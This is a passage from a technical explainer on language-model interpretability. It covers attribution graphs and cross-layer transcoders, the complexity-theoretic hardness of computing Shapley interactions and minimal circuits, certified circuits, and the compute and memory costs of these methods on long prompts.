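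The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed by features for familiar names. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but by default they don't appear in the graph.

### Checking a graph by changing features

Researchers can test a graph's predictions in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature, one at a time, in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

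Part of this agreement is built in, because the researchers froze the attention patterns during the test, which makes a direct edge almost certain to be confirmed. The informative predictions are about indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which changes a third. These predictions are less accurate over long distances. When the researchers made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially with each further layer.

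Case studies test only a few important features. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features were active before the model had produced "an" and fed into features promoting "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts that the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, whereas boosting random features didn't help. The same changes had almost no effect on prompts where the answer was "a", the more common article, so the features explain only the choice of "an".

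These successes depend partly on the choice of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several related features together and pick the range of layers with the largest effect, and they often have to set features to negative values before the output changes noticeably. Their experiments support the broad outline of a circuit more than the strength of any particular edge.

### Explaining the attention patterns

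Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can trace what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word. Similarly, when the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they found many prompts for which this makes the graphs essentially useless.

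Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. A head decides how much attention one position pays to another by calculating a score from the residual stream at both. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over i and j of a(i) × a(j) × [v(i) · W v(j)] + terms for biases and errors,

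where i runs over the features at the position that is looking, j over those at the position it looks at, v is a feature's vector and W combines the head's query and key matrices.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads matched the features used to find a name, on the second "Aunt", with the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the attention scores of 3–10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to a wrong option made the model choose that option.

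If 100 features are active at each position, each attention score has 10,000 feature pairs. The running example has 1,024 heads and about 500,000 pairs of positions, so a full list would have about 5 trillion terms. Researchers therefore examine only the heads that carry an important edge.

Identifying those heads is hard because an edge between distant layers can pass through many sequences of heads. With 32 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them all, ten layers allow 33¹⁰ routes, or about 1.5 quadrillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by replacing transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break down the residual stream into features. They train these at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and at most one head at a time. But because these features don't replace the MLPs, the edges through an MLP are only approximate and may apply only to the prompt under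 study.

The method also explains individual attention scores rather than the final attention pattern, which depends on how the scores of all the earlier positions compare. A head may attend to "Sally" mainly because something lowered the scores of the other words, and researchers still have to find such effects by hand. Another approach trains a sparse replacement for the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, offers this approach for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

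### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Critics argue that CLTs misrepresent the model in a more basic way, because their training rewards them for leaving out steps in the middle layers. The argument starts from the penalty for an active feature, which is proportional to

tanh(c × length of all its decoder vectors joined together × activation),

where c is a constant and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. Set c and the activation to 1. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a later layer, the joint length is √2 and the penalty rises only to 0.89. Using a second feature for the later layer would bring the total to 1.52. The CLT therefore saves most of a feature's penalty whenever an early feature can predict what a later MLP will do.

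This is harmless if the later layer only repeats or amplifies what the early one did, but misleading if that later layer performs a new step. For example, a network might have two layers and four yes-or-no inputs. The first layer checks whether inputs 1 and 2 differ and whether inputs 3 and 4 differ, and the second checks whether both answers are yes. Only four of the 16 possible input combinations lead to a final yes. A CLT can give each of these four combinations its own first-layer feature, which writes the final answer directly into the second layer's output. It then needs only one active feature instead of the three in a faithful account, and its graph has no second step. CLTs trained on a network of this kind do learn to predict the second layer perfectly without using any second-layer features.

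The problem may be milder in large models, which have far too many possible inputs for a complete lookup table. But there are signs of it in GPT-2 Small, where CLTs concentrate their active features in the first layer, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way spread them fairly evenly. This doesn't settle which account is right, because nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the merging of features across layers by a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) as both a strength and a risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the CLT merges into features in the first layer. This makes the CLT's graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph does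 not show. They write that the CLT is unfaithful if the model really does use this reinforcement.

Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues report in another part of the joint review that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2 and a small Llama model, even with the same number of parameters. This is weak evidence on the disputed point, because skipping steps in the graph can raise the score even if the model doesn't skip them. Suppose a fifth of every node's input comes from error nodes. A path of two edges between features then keeps 0.8² = 64% of its influence free of errors, and a path of four edges keeps 41%. Tests that change features in the original model are more informative, and Ameisen and colleagues found that the two kinds of transcoder did about equally well on them.

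Penalising each decoder vector separately would reduce the incentive but not remove it. In the example above, the lengths would add up to 2 instead of √2, giving a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96, still well below 1.52. A more practical safeguard is to build the graph with both kinds of transcoder and use experiments to check any step that appears in only one.

Both kinds can also break up patterns that span many prompts. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a form of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Each graph traces one calculation, such as 36 + 59, and may not reveal the general method.

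### The time it takes to read a graph

Someone still has to work out what the features mean, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. Finding these texts also takes computation. Yang and colleagues did this only for the roughly 1,000 features in one pruned graph, and it took 20 hours on an H100, 60 times as long as building the graph. Finding the texts for every feature in advance makes this another one-off computation.

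The reader then groups features that play the same role into supernodes. For example, three features might respond to "digital" in different contexts, but for an acronym, all that matters is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering similar features, but no method worked well enough for all their cases. Labels can also be wrong. The researchers at first mislabeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for sums that end in 5, and noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every two-digit addition.

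Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe software that replaces much of this work, which they put at about two hours per prompt for an experienced person:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them.
2. The software records where each feature in the graph is active in these new prompts.
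3. Fixed rules assign each feature a role, such as detecting "Texas" or promoting the output "Austin".
4. Features with the same role and name become one supernode.

The new prompts add only a few forward passes. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the software grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, and the resulting graph had a replacement score of 0.53. A graph annotated by a person used 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.30. This comparison is biased toward the software because graphs with more features usually score higher.

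Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the labels could be used to change the model's answer. In prompts about other states, they suppressed the supernodes for that state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas, and Austin. The answer changed to "Austin" for 40 of 49 states with the automatic labels and 38 with the human ones, but for none with random features. The two results aren't fully independent, because both tests used automatic labels to choose which features to suppress, as nobody had annotated the other states by hand.

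Swaps between all pairs of states succeeded 73% of the time. The rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. These rates count the best result for each pair over several combinations of supernodes and strengths, but the random features were scored the same way and did worse on every topic. All the prompts follow a fixed template with a known intermediate step, such as the state that links a city to its state capital. A user's question usually has no such template, so the software would have to find the relevant concepts without knowing what steps to expect.

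## What complexity theory proves about both problems

Any exact interaction method that uses only the model's outputs has to run the model on all 2ⁿ masked samples. Complexity theory also limits how efficiently algorithms that use the weights can compute exact interactions, and how efficiently any search, including one better than ACDC, can find the smallest circuit. These limits apply to every algorithm, including those not yet invented.

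An algorithm is considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting all the choices that make such a formula true. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of the running time depends only on one chosen quantity, which may be small in practice. A problem is inapproximable if no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a stated margin of the best one. All these hardness results rest on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which implies that NP-hard problems have no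 efficient algorithms. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP.

Computing exact interactions is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of input variables, n, because it takes 2ⁿ model runs, each in polynomial time. The Shanghai group relies on this when it limits n to about ten.

### Reading the weights is not enough

Neural networks can compute logical formulas, so questions about formulas can be turned into questions about networks. For any formula F, we can build a network with one input for each variable and an extra input, y. An unmasked variable counts as true and a masked one as false, and the network outputs 1 if F is true and y is visible, and 0 otherwise. Revealing y then changes the output by 1 if the visible variables satisfy F, and by 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of y is a weighted average of these changes over all sets of visible variables. Every set has a positive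 weight, so the value is above zero exactly when F has a solution. An efficient algorithm for exact Shapley values would therefore solve satisfiability efficiently, so computing them is NP-hard even when the algorithm can read all the network's weights.

A similar construction shows that computing a single Harsanyi dividend can be #P-hard. The network receives a second copy of each input and outputs 1 only if F is true and every copy matches its original. Each solution of F then corresponds to one set of visible inputs with an even number of members, so it adds 1 to the dividend of the full set. That dividend therefore equals the number of solutions, which is 3 for the formula "A or B".

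Both arguments use a fixed baseline. Much of the published theory instead defines v(S) as an average over random replacements for the masked inputs, which makes even one value hard to compute. For a yes-or-no classifier, this average is the number of ways to fill in the masked inputs that produce a yes, divided by the number of possible fillings. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing the first number is #P-complete (#P-hard, and itself a counting problem of this kind) for multilayer perceptrons, and even for a single perceptron, which only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

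### Which models are easy

For decision trees, the same count takes polynomial time. Each leaf depends only on the variables tested along its path, so if the path tests three of 20 missing inputs, the leaf covers 2¹⁷ (131,072) fillings at once. This structure also lets methods that use trees as surrogates calculate Shapley values without running the original model again.

Additive models sum a separate function of each input, and their Shapley values are easy to compute in some cases and hard in others. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) assumes that the inputs are independent and uses the averaged v(S). If the model's output is the sum itself, an input's Shapley value is its own function's value minus that function's average. Computing this takes polynomial time if each input has only a few possible values. If the inputs can take a huge range of values, the computation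 remains easy when the functions are smooth curves made of cubic polynomials, but becomes #P-complete when they are neural networks, whose averages are hard to compute.

Turning the sum into a yes-or-no answer makes the problem #P-complete for all these models, because whether one input changes the answer depends on all the others. Bassan and colleagues found that when each input has few possible values, the running time grows with the size of the coefficients, so the problem stays manageable if the coefficients have low precision. The easy cases don't cover a language model's log-odds, which are also a numerical output but not a sum of separate effects.

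### Why sampling works for Shapley values

These proofs concern exact values. Suppose F has 100 variables and a single solution, in which 50 of them are true. The Shapley value of y is then 50! × 50! ÷ 101!, or about 10⁻³¹. Random sampling will almost certainly miss the solution and return 0, which is wrong by only about 10⁻³¹. That is well within the small additive error, such as 0.1, that permutation sampling guarantees.

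A guarantee on relative error, such as "within 10% of the true value", would be much harder to give. The algorithm would have to distinguish 10⁻³¹ from 0, and so decide whether F has a solution. An explanation loses little without this guarantee, because a word with a Shapley value of 10⁻³¹ has no practical importance.

Allowing additive error doesn't make the Harsanyi dividend easier to compute in the same way. In the construction with copied inputs, the dividend is 0 if F has no solution and at least 1 if it has one. An estimate guaranteed to be within 0.4 of the dividend would therefore be enough to decide whether F has a solution, so approximating a dividend this closely is NP-hard too.

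### Finding the smallest sufficient circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, carry out a similar analysis for circuits. Their basic problem is to take a multilayer perceptron, one input and a number u, and find at most u neurons that produce the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. Finding such a circuit is NP-hard, although checking a proposed one takes only one run.

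The proof encodes the question of whether a group of people includes four who are all friends with one another. The network has one neuron for each person and one for each friendship. A friendship neuron is active only if both friends' neurons are, and the output neuron is active if at least six friendship neurons are. Four mutual friends have six friendships, so their neurons, together with the input and output neurons, form a circuit of 12. A circuit of that size can reproduce the output only if four mutual friends exist. The general problem, which asks for any given number of mutual friends, is called clique and is NP-hard.

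This network has only four layers, counting the input and output, and all its connections have a weight of 0 or 1. Making networks shallower therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, which lies in choosing among the many neurons within a layer. The problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable in depth, or even in depth and circuit size together. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, but this doesn't help when a model has hundreds of thousands of them.

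On the input side, Barceló and colleagues found some evidence that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones, using a finer scale that distinguishes degrees of difficulty among hard problems. But explaining shallow networks can still be hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are, is NP-hard with just one hidden layer.

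Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder. This version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP, because even checking a proposed circuit may require going through all the inputs. The version for a single input can at least be translated into satisfiability, which existing software solves reasonably well in practice. With activation patching instead of removal, the version for known inputs is also NP-complete.

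Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't make the search tractable in general. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and efficient schemes that can get within any chosen percentage of its size. They also rule out three weaker guarantees: being right on all but a few problems, being right with high probability, and always being right but only usually fast. The result on percentages doesn't by itself exclude a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size. The results also don't cover circuits that match the output only approximately, which practical methods nearly always accept. Adolfi and colleagues leave that case for future work.

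### Quasi-minimal circuits

An easier goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm:

1. Put the neurons in some order of removal, for example by gradient scores, with the least important first.
2. Note that the network works with no neurons removed and fails with all of them removed.
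3. Remove the first half of the list and run the network. If it still works, the point of failure is further along; if not, look earlier.
4. Keep halving the interval until removing one more neuron turns a working circuit into a failing one.

The last working circuit is the result, and the next neuron on the list is its breaking point. In the running example, the 458,752 MLP neurons require 19 such tests plus one run for the original output, which takes less than a second in total, provided that removing all these neurons changes the model's output.

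The guarantee is weak because if an essential neuron comes first on the list, every later test fails and the algorithm returns the entire network. The quality of the circuit therefore depends almost entirely on the ordering. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC often gives interesting results because its one-at-a-time removal is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, although it is unlikely to find minimal ones. They think this also helps explain why its circuits can contain superfluous parts and vary so much between tasks.

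### Circuits with proofs attached

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define stronger kinds of minimality and search for circuits with mathematical guarantees. They illustrate the differences with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component 1 carries x₂, components 2 and 3 both carry x₁, components 4 and 5 both carry 1 only when x₁ and x₂ differ, and component 6 is always 0. The network outputs 1 only if an odd number of components are 1, so its output always equals x₂.

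| Kind of circuit | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | removing one known component breaks it |
| Locally minimal | 1, 2, 3 | removing any single component breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | 2, 4 | removing any group of components breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | no working circuit is smaller |

The circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 fails if only component 2 or only component 3 is removed, but it works if both are removed, because their effects cancel. Testing components one at a time can't reveal that component 1 is enough on its own.

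Finding a locally minimal circuit may require repeated passes through the components, so the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. If each test were one run, a single pass through the running example's MLP neurons would take about five hours, and repeated passes could take more than 130 years. A single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the toy network, where component 1 is faithful alone but not together with component 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that some of their own, stricter tests of faithfulness are monotonic under certain conditions.

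These tests cover infinitely many cases. One certifies that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's for every input in a small region around the given ones. The other certifies the same when the removed components are set to any activations they could take on inputs from such a region, not only to zeros or averages. To check this, the software joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, then bounds the difference between their outputs.

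The experiments used small image classifiers of the kind found in verification competitions. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for the other datasets. The table compares the certified search over input regions with an ordinary search that tests only sampled inputs. All the certified circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region, and the third column shows how many of the ordinary ones did.

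| Dataset | Ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that held | Certified search | Average size of certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 7 |
| MNIST | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 16 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 19 |

Certified circuits were slightly larger than ordinary ones, but took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find. Certifying the patched activations took up to 90 minutes. None of the experiments involved a language model, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers, although improving rapidly, are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

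### What each family gives up

Practical methods in both families solve easier problems instead of the hard ones. Sparse interaction methods such as SPEX avoid the 2ⁿ runs by assuming Fourier sparsity, which a researcher can test for each prompt by predicting the outputs on new masks.

Passing such a test doesn't rule out exceptions. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example with a digit classifier whose input is 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its decisions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were necessary to preserve them on all 4.3 billion possible inputs.

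Circuit heuristics have no comparable assumption that would let them find the smallest circuit quickly. ACDC and EAP are fast because they don't require the circuit to be minimal, and EAP doesn't guarantee that the edges it selects will work together. But a researcher can test a finished circuit on new prompts about as easily as a surrogate on new masks. Such tests show whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour, but not whether a much smaller one would too. This limitation matters mainly to someone who claims that every part of the circuit is necessary.

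The comparison is also somewhat unfair to circuits, which have to identify parts of the model as well as reproduce its outputs.

### Do worst-case results apply to trained networks?

An NP-hardness proof shows only that some networks are difficult to analyze, such as those built to encode friendship puzzles. Language models are not trained to encode such puzzles, so they could be much easier to analyze.

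Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about the structure of trained networks to assume this. Worst-case analysis then identifies which problems can be solved without extra assumptions. They also argue that experiments suggest the worst case is a lower bound on practical difficulty, citing studies in which heuristics returned circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary. One of these, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), tested six published circuits. Those that programmers had built into a model had the ideal properties, while those researchers had discovered in transformers had them to varying degrees.

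The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second is not. A search can return a poor circuit because its gradient estimates are inaccurate or because the behaviour has no small circuit. A hardness proof also can't set a minimum difficulty for any particular network. For small networks, the results of Hadad and colleagues are evidence against the second part. They calculated a lower limit on the size of any certified circuit, and in some runs a simple one-pass search reached that limit, so its circuit was provably the smallest.

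Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, such as redundancy, although they think the evidence so far is against it. Redundancy would make it easier to find a working circuit because the network would contain more of them, but the researcher would then face several competing explanations.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

In the toy network above, component 1 alone computes the right output, and so do components 2 and 4 together. The two circuits share no components, and neither contains an unnecessary one.

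The same thing happens in networks that learn from data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and many reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Even for a single circuit, they found several consistent ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates. They also took two different algorithms for XOR, searched for each inside the network, and found that each fitted perfectly in several places.

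XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit is more likely to match it by coincidence than to match a language model on thousands of prompts. But when Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they also found different circuits that worked equally well.

Stricter criteria don't necessarily single out one circuit. The original study of the IOI task required a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal, and formally defined each term. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* shows that a circuit can meet all three definitions even when a smaller one also meets them. Counting the alternatives is no easier than finding the best one, since Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting the sufficient circuits for one input is #P-complete. A researcher could instead look for a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, so that removing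 the set disables them all, but finding a small set is also NP-hard.

Interactions are less ambiguous in this respect. Each Harsanyi dividend has exactly one value once the researcher has fixed the input variables, the baseline and the output number. However, the Shanghai group's division of interactions into AND and OR types brings back some of the ambiguity.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. Someone who wants to predict or change the model's behaviour can use any circuit that passes the relevant tests, but learning how the model arrives at its answer requires further evidence to choose between those circuits.

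## How the costs grow with the length of the prompt

A longer prompt raises the cost of an explanation in two ways: each run takes more computation, and most methods need more runs. In the running example, a run over T tokens takes

16 billion × T + 262,144 × T² operations.

The second term, for attention, rises from less than 2% of the total at 1,000 tokens to 14% at 10,000 and 62% at 100,000. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 260 times as much computation per run as one of 1,000.

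If every token is an input variable, the methods need the following computation:

- **Exact interactions:** 2ᵀ runs.
- **SPEX:** 3 × 256 = 768 masks, each run unshifted and with 40, 55, 70 or 85 shifts for the four lengths in the table.
- **ProxySPEX:** 2 × T × log₂(T) runs.
- **EAP:** two forward passes, one backward pass and 13 billion operations per token to score the edges.
- **Full attribution graph:** one backward pass for each of 200 × T active features, counted as one forward-pass equivalent each.
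- **Capped attribution graph:** 7,500 backward passes.

The table gives the compute needed in forward-pass equivalents, with the time on one GPU in brackets. An asterisk marks prompts longer than those in the published tests.

| Method | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 (0.004 seconds) | 1 (0.04 seconds) | 1 (0.47 seconds) | 1 (10.6 seconds) |
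| Exact interactions | 1.3 × 10³⁰* | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹* | 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰* | 10³⁰¹⁰³* |
| SPEX | 31,488 (2 minutes) | 43,008 (29 minutes) | 54,528* (7 hours) | 66,048* (8 days) |
| ProxySPEX | 1,329 (5 seconds) | 19,932* (14 minutes) | 265,754* (34 hours) | 3.3 million* (1.1 years) |
| EAP | 3.8 (0.02 seconds) | 3.8* (0.16 seconds) | 3.9* (1.8 seconds) | 4.2* (45 seconds) |
| Full graph | 20,000 (80 seconds) | 200,000* (2.2 hours) | 2 million* (11 days) | 20 million* (6.7 years) |
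| Capped graph | 7,500 (30 seconds) | 7,500* (5 minutes) | 7,500* (58 minutes) | 7,500* (22 hours) |

SPEX appears to need fewer runs than ProxySPEX on long prompts only because its row keeps the number of bins fixed. If the number of bins had to grow in proportion to the prompt's length from 1,000 tokens onwards, SPEX would need about 550,000 runs at 10,000 tokens and 6.6 million at 100,000, twice as many as ProxySPEX. At 100,000 tokens, ProxySPEX would also have to train its trees on a table of 3.3 million masks, which takes up 42 gigabytes even at one bit per entry.

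EAP is the only method in the table that stays under a minute. EAP-IG with 20 steps would take only about 11 minutes at 100,000 tokens. But nobody has shown that the scores remain useful at this length, and EAP-IG already performed poorly on single exam questions.

### The longest prompts tested

The longest inputs in the SPEX tests were film reviews of 1,024–2,047 words, but that test used DistilBERT, which in its standard versions reads at most 512 tokens, so the later words may have had no effect on the output. The DROP passages of 512–1,023 words, on which SPEX had an R² of 0.55, are more reliable evidence of the input length it can handle. ProxySPEX has worked on inputs of up to 512 words, and the Shanghai group's exact method has worked on inputs of 15 tokens.

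Tests of circuit methods mostly use even shorter prompts. Wu and Barez used single exam questions, and the longest attribution-graph example described earlier was an image of 256 tokens with a short question. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stream* that many recent studies explicitly leave prompts of more than 100 tokens to future work.

### Masking sentences or documents

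The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to mask larger pieces. At 25 tokens per sentence, a prompt of 100,000 tokens has 4,000 sentences. ProxySPEX would need about 96,000 runs to mask sentences, which would take 12 days instead of the 1.1 years for individual tokens. With 100 sections, it would need 1,329 runs, or 4 hours. A researcher who divides the prompt into ten chapters can calculate all their interactions exactly in 3 hours.

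Larger pieces can also be easier to understand. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for meaningful parts of a programming prompt. In one example, these parts include the task description, a constraint on upper and lower case, and the definition of a vowel. A programmer can see at once from their scores if the model seems to have ignored a whole requirement, whereas scores for single tokens spread the credit over fragments of words. When the researchers inserted irrelevant passages that didn't change the model's output, FeatureSHAP consistently gave them negligible scores.

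Grouping words into pieces hides the interactions within each piece by merging them into that piece's effect. If "very good" becomes a single input variable in the earlier example "not very good", its dividend is 4, the sum of 3 for "good" and 1 for "very" and "good" together. The dividend between "not" and "very good" is −3, the sum of 0 for "not" and "very", −4 for "not" and "good", and 1 for all three words. In general, the dividend of a set of pieces is the sum of the dividends of all sets of words that lie within those pieces and include at least one word from each.

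If the whole phrase is one variable, its dividend is 0 and does not reveal the negation. Masking sentences is therefore suitable for studying questions such as which facts the model combined, but not for studying how it read a particular sentence.

Deleting the masked pieces instead of replacing them with neutral tokens would shorten each run. With half the text deleted, a run takes about half the computation for a 1,000-token prompt and about a third for a 100,000-token prompt, where attention accounts for most of the computation. But deletion also moves the remaining words closer together, which can itself change the output.

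### Searching from coarse to fine

A researcher can recover some of the lost detail by dividing only the important pieces further. Kang and colleagues describe earlier methods that score paragraphs first and then move on to sentences and words, although these methods don't explicitly calculate interactions. ProxySPEX could be used in the same way on a prompt of 100,000 tokens:

1. Divide the prompt into 100 sections and find the three most influential, which takes 1,329 runs.
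2. Divide those three sections into 120 sentences and find the five most influential, which takes 1,658 runs.
3. Divide those five sentences into 125 tokens and find their interactions, which takes 1,741 runs.

The total is 4,728 runs, or 14 hours, about 700 times fewer than for all tokens at once.

The search can fail at the first step. If one sentence in a section raises the output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the section may seem unimportant, and the search discards it without testing either sentence. The search also misses a fact that appears in ten different sections, because at least one copy is almost always visible. The interactions found in the last step depend on the rest of the prompt, which stays visible and fixed. Masking all the discarded sections together would reveal some of these failures with one extra run.

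### Reusing computation for unchanged text

In a decoder-only model, later tokens can't affect the activations of earlier ones. Software can therefore save a passage's attention keys and values and reuse them in every run that starts with that passage. This technique, called prefix caching, gives the same output as a full run, apart from small rounding differences.

The saving is large if the input variables are all at the end of the prompt. Suppose a 1,000-token question follows a document of 99,000 tokens, and the researcher wants to explain only the effect of the question's wording. Each run then processes 1,000 tokens instead of 100,000, which reduces the number of operations from 4,221 trillion to 68 trillion. The reduction is less than a hundredfold because the new tokens still have to attend to the whole document. ProxySPEX would take about an hour instead of 58 hours. The saved keys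 and values take up 13 gigabytes if, as in Llama 3, groups of four heads share them.

Caching helps much less if the input variables are spread over the whole prompt. With ten equal segments and all 1,024 masked samples, software can arrange the runs as a tree, processing the two versions of the first segment, then the four versions of the first two, and so on. This takes 2,046 segment computations instead of 10,240, a fivefold saving on short prompts. The saving falls to about 3.5-fold at 100,000 tokens, because the later segments have the most versions and also require the most attention computation. ProxySPEX's random masks rarely match beyond the first few segments, so caching saves less than a tenth for 100 sections.

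Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to reuse more than an unchanged prefix. They ran the model once in full, then removed a passage only from the attention of a single layer and used a small network to estimate the effect on the output without running the remaining layers. This took far less computation per passage, but on mathematical problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores reached only 107 on a measure of faithfulness, compared with 231 when they removed each passage and ran the whole model again.

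### Memory for gradients

EAP needs few forward-pass equivalents at any length, but its memory use can become a problem. At the rate given in the first section, the activations for a backward pass take 520 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. Software can instead save only the input to each layer, which takes 26 gigabytes, and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass of computation.

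EAP also needs the difference between each component's output on the clean and corrupted prompts. If the software stores every attention head's output at the model's full width, these differences take 870 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. Each head first produces 128 numbers per token, which a matrix then expands to 4,096. Storing the 128 numbers and expanding them when needed reduces the total to about 52 gigabytes. EAP can probably run on very long prompts, but not with simple code that keeps everything in memory.

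### Circuits that distinguish token positions

An edge in a circuit usually represents a connection at all token positions together, so the number of edges in the running example stays at 1.59 million however long the prompt is. But such an edge doesn't show where in the prompt the connection matters. If an edge has an effect of +1 at one token and −1 at another, its total score is 0, and EAP discards it.

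A position-aware circuit treats the connection at each token as a separate edge. In the running example, this gives 1.59 billion edges at 1,000 tokens and 159 billion at 100,000. EAP already calculates a score for each position before adding the scores up, so keeping them separate takes no extra runs. Storing the scores at four bytes each takes 6.4 gigabytes at 1,000 tokens and 640 gigabytes at 100,000. ACDC would need about two years for a single pair of 1,000-token prompts.

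A circuit for a general task creates another difficulty, because the tenth token in one prompt may be unrelated to the tenth token in another. One compromise is to group the tokens by their role, such as the question, the answer options and each document, so that prompts of different lengths could share a circuit. With 20 groups, there would be 32 million edges. Grouping loses the differences between tokens in the same group, just as masking a whole sentence loses the differences between its tokens.

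### Graphs with too many features

Attribution graphs have separate nodes for each token position, so the number of nodes grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and the number of possible edges grows with the square of the length.

| Tokens | Active features | Matrix for the full graph | Matrix for the capped graph | Features expanded in the capped graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 1.9 gigabytes | 0.7 gigabytes | 38% |
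| 1,000 | 200,000 | 186 gigabytes | 7 gigabytes | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2 million | 19 terabytes | 70 gigabytes | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 20 million | 1.9 petabytes | 700 gigabytes | 0.04% |

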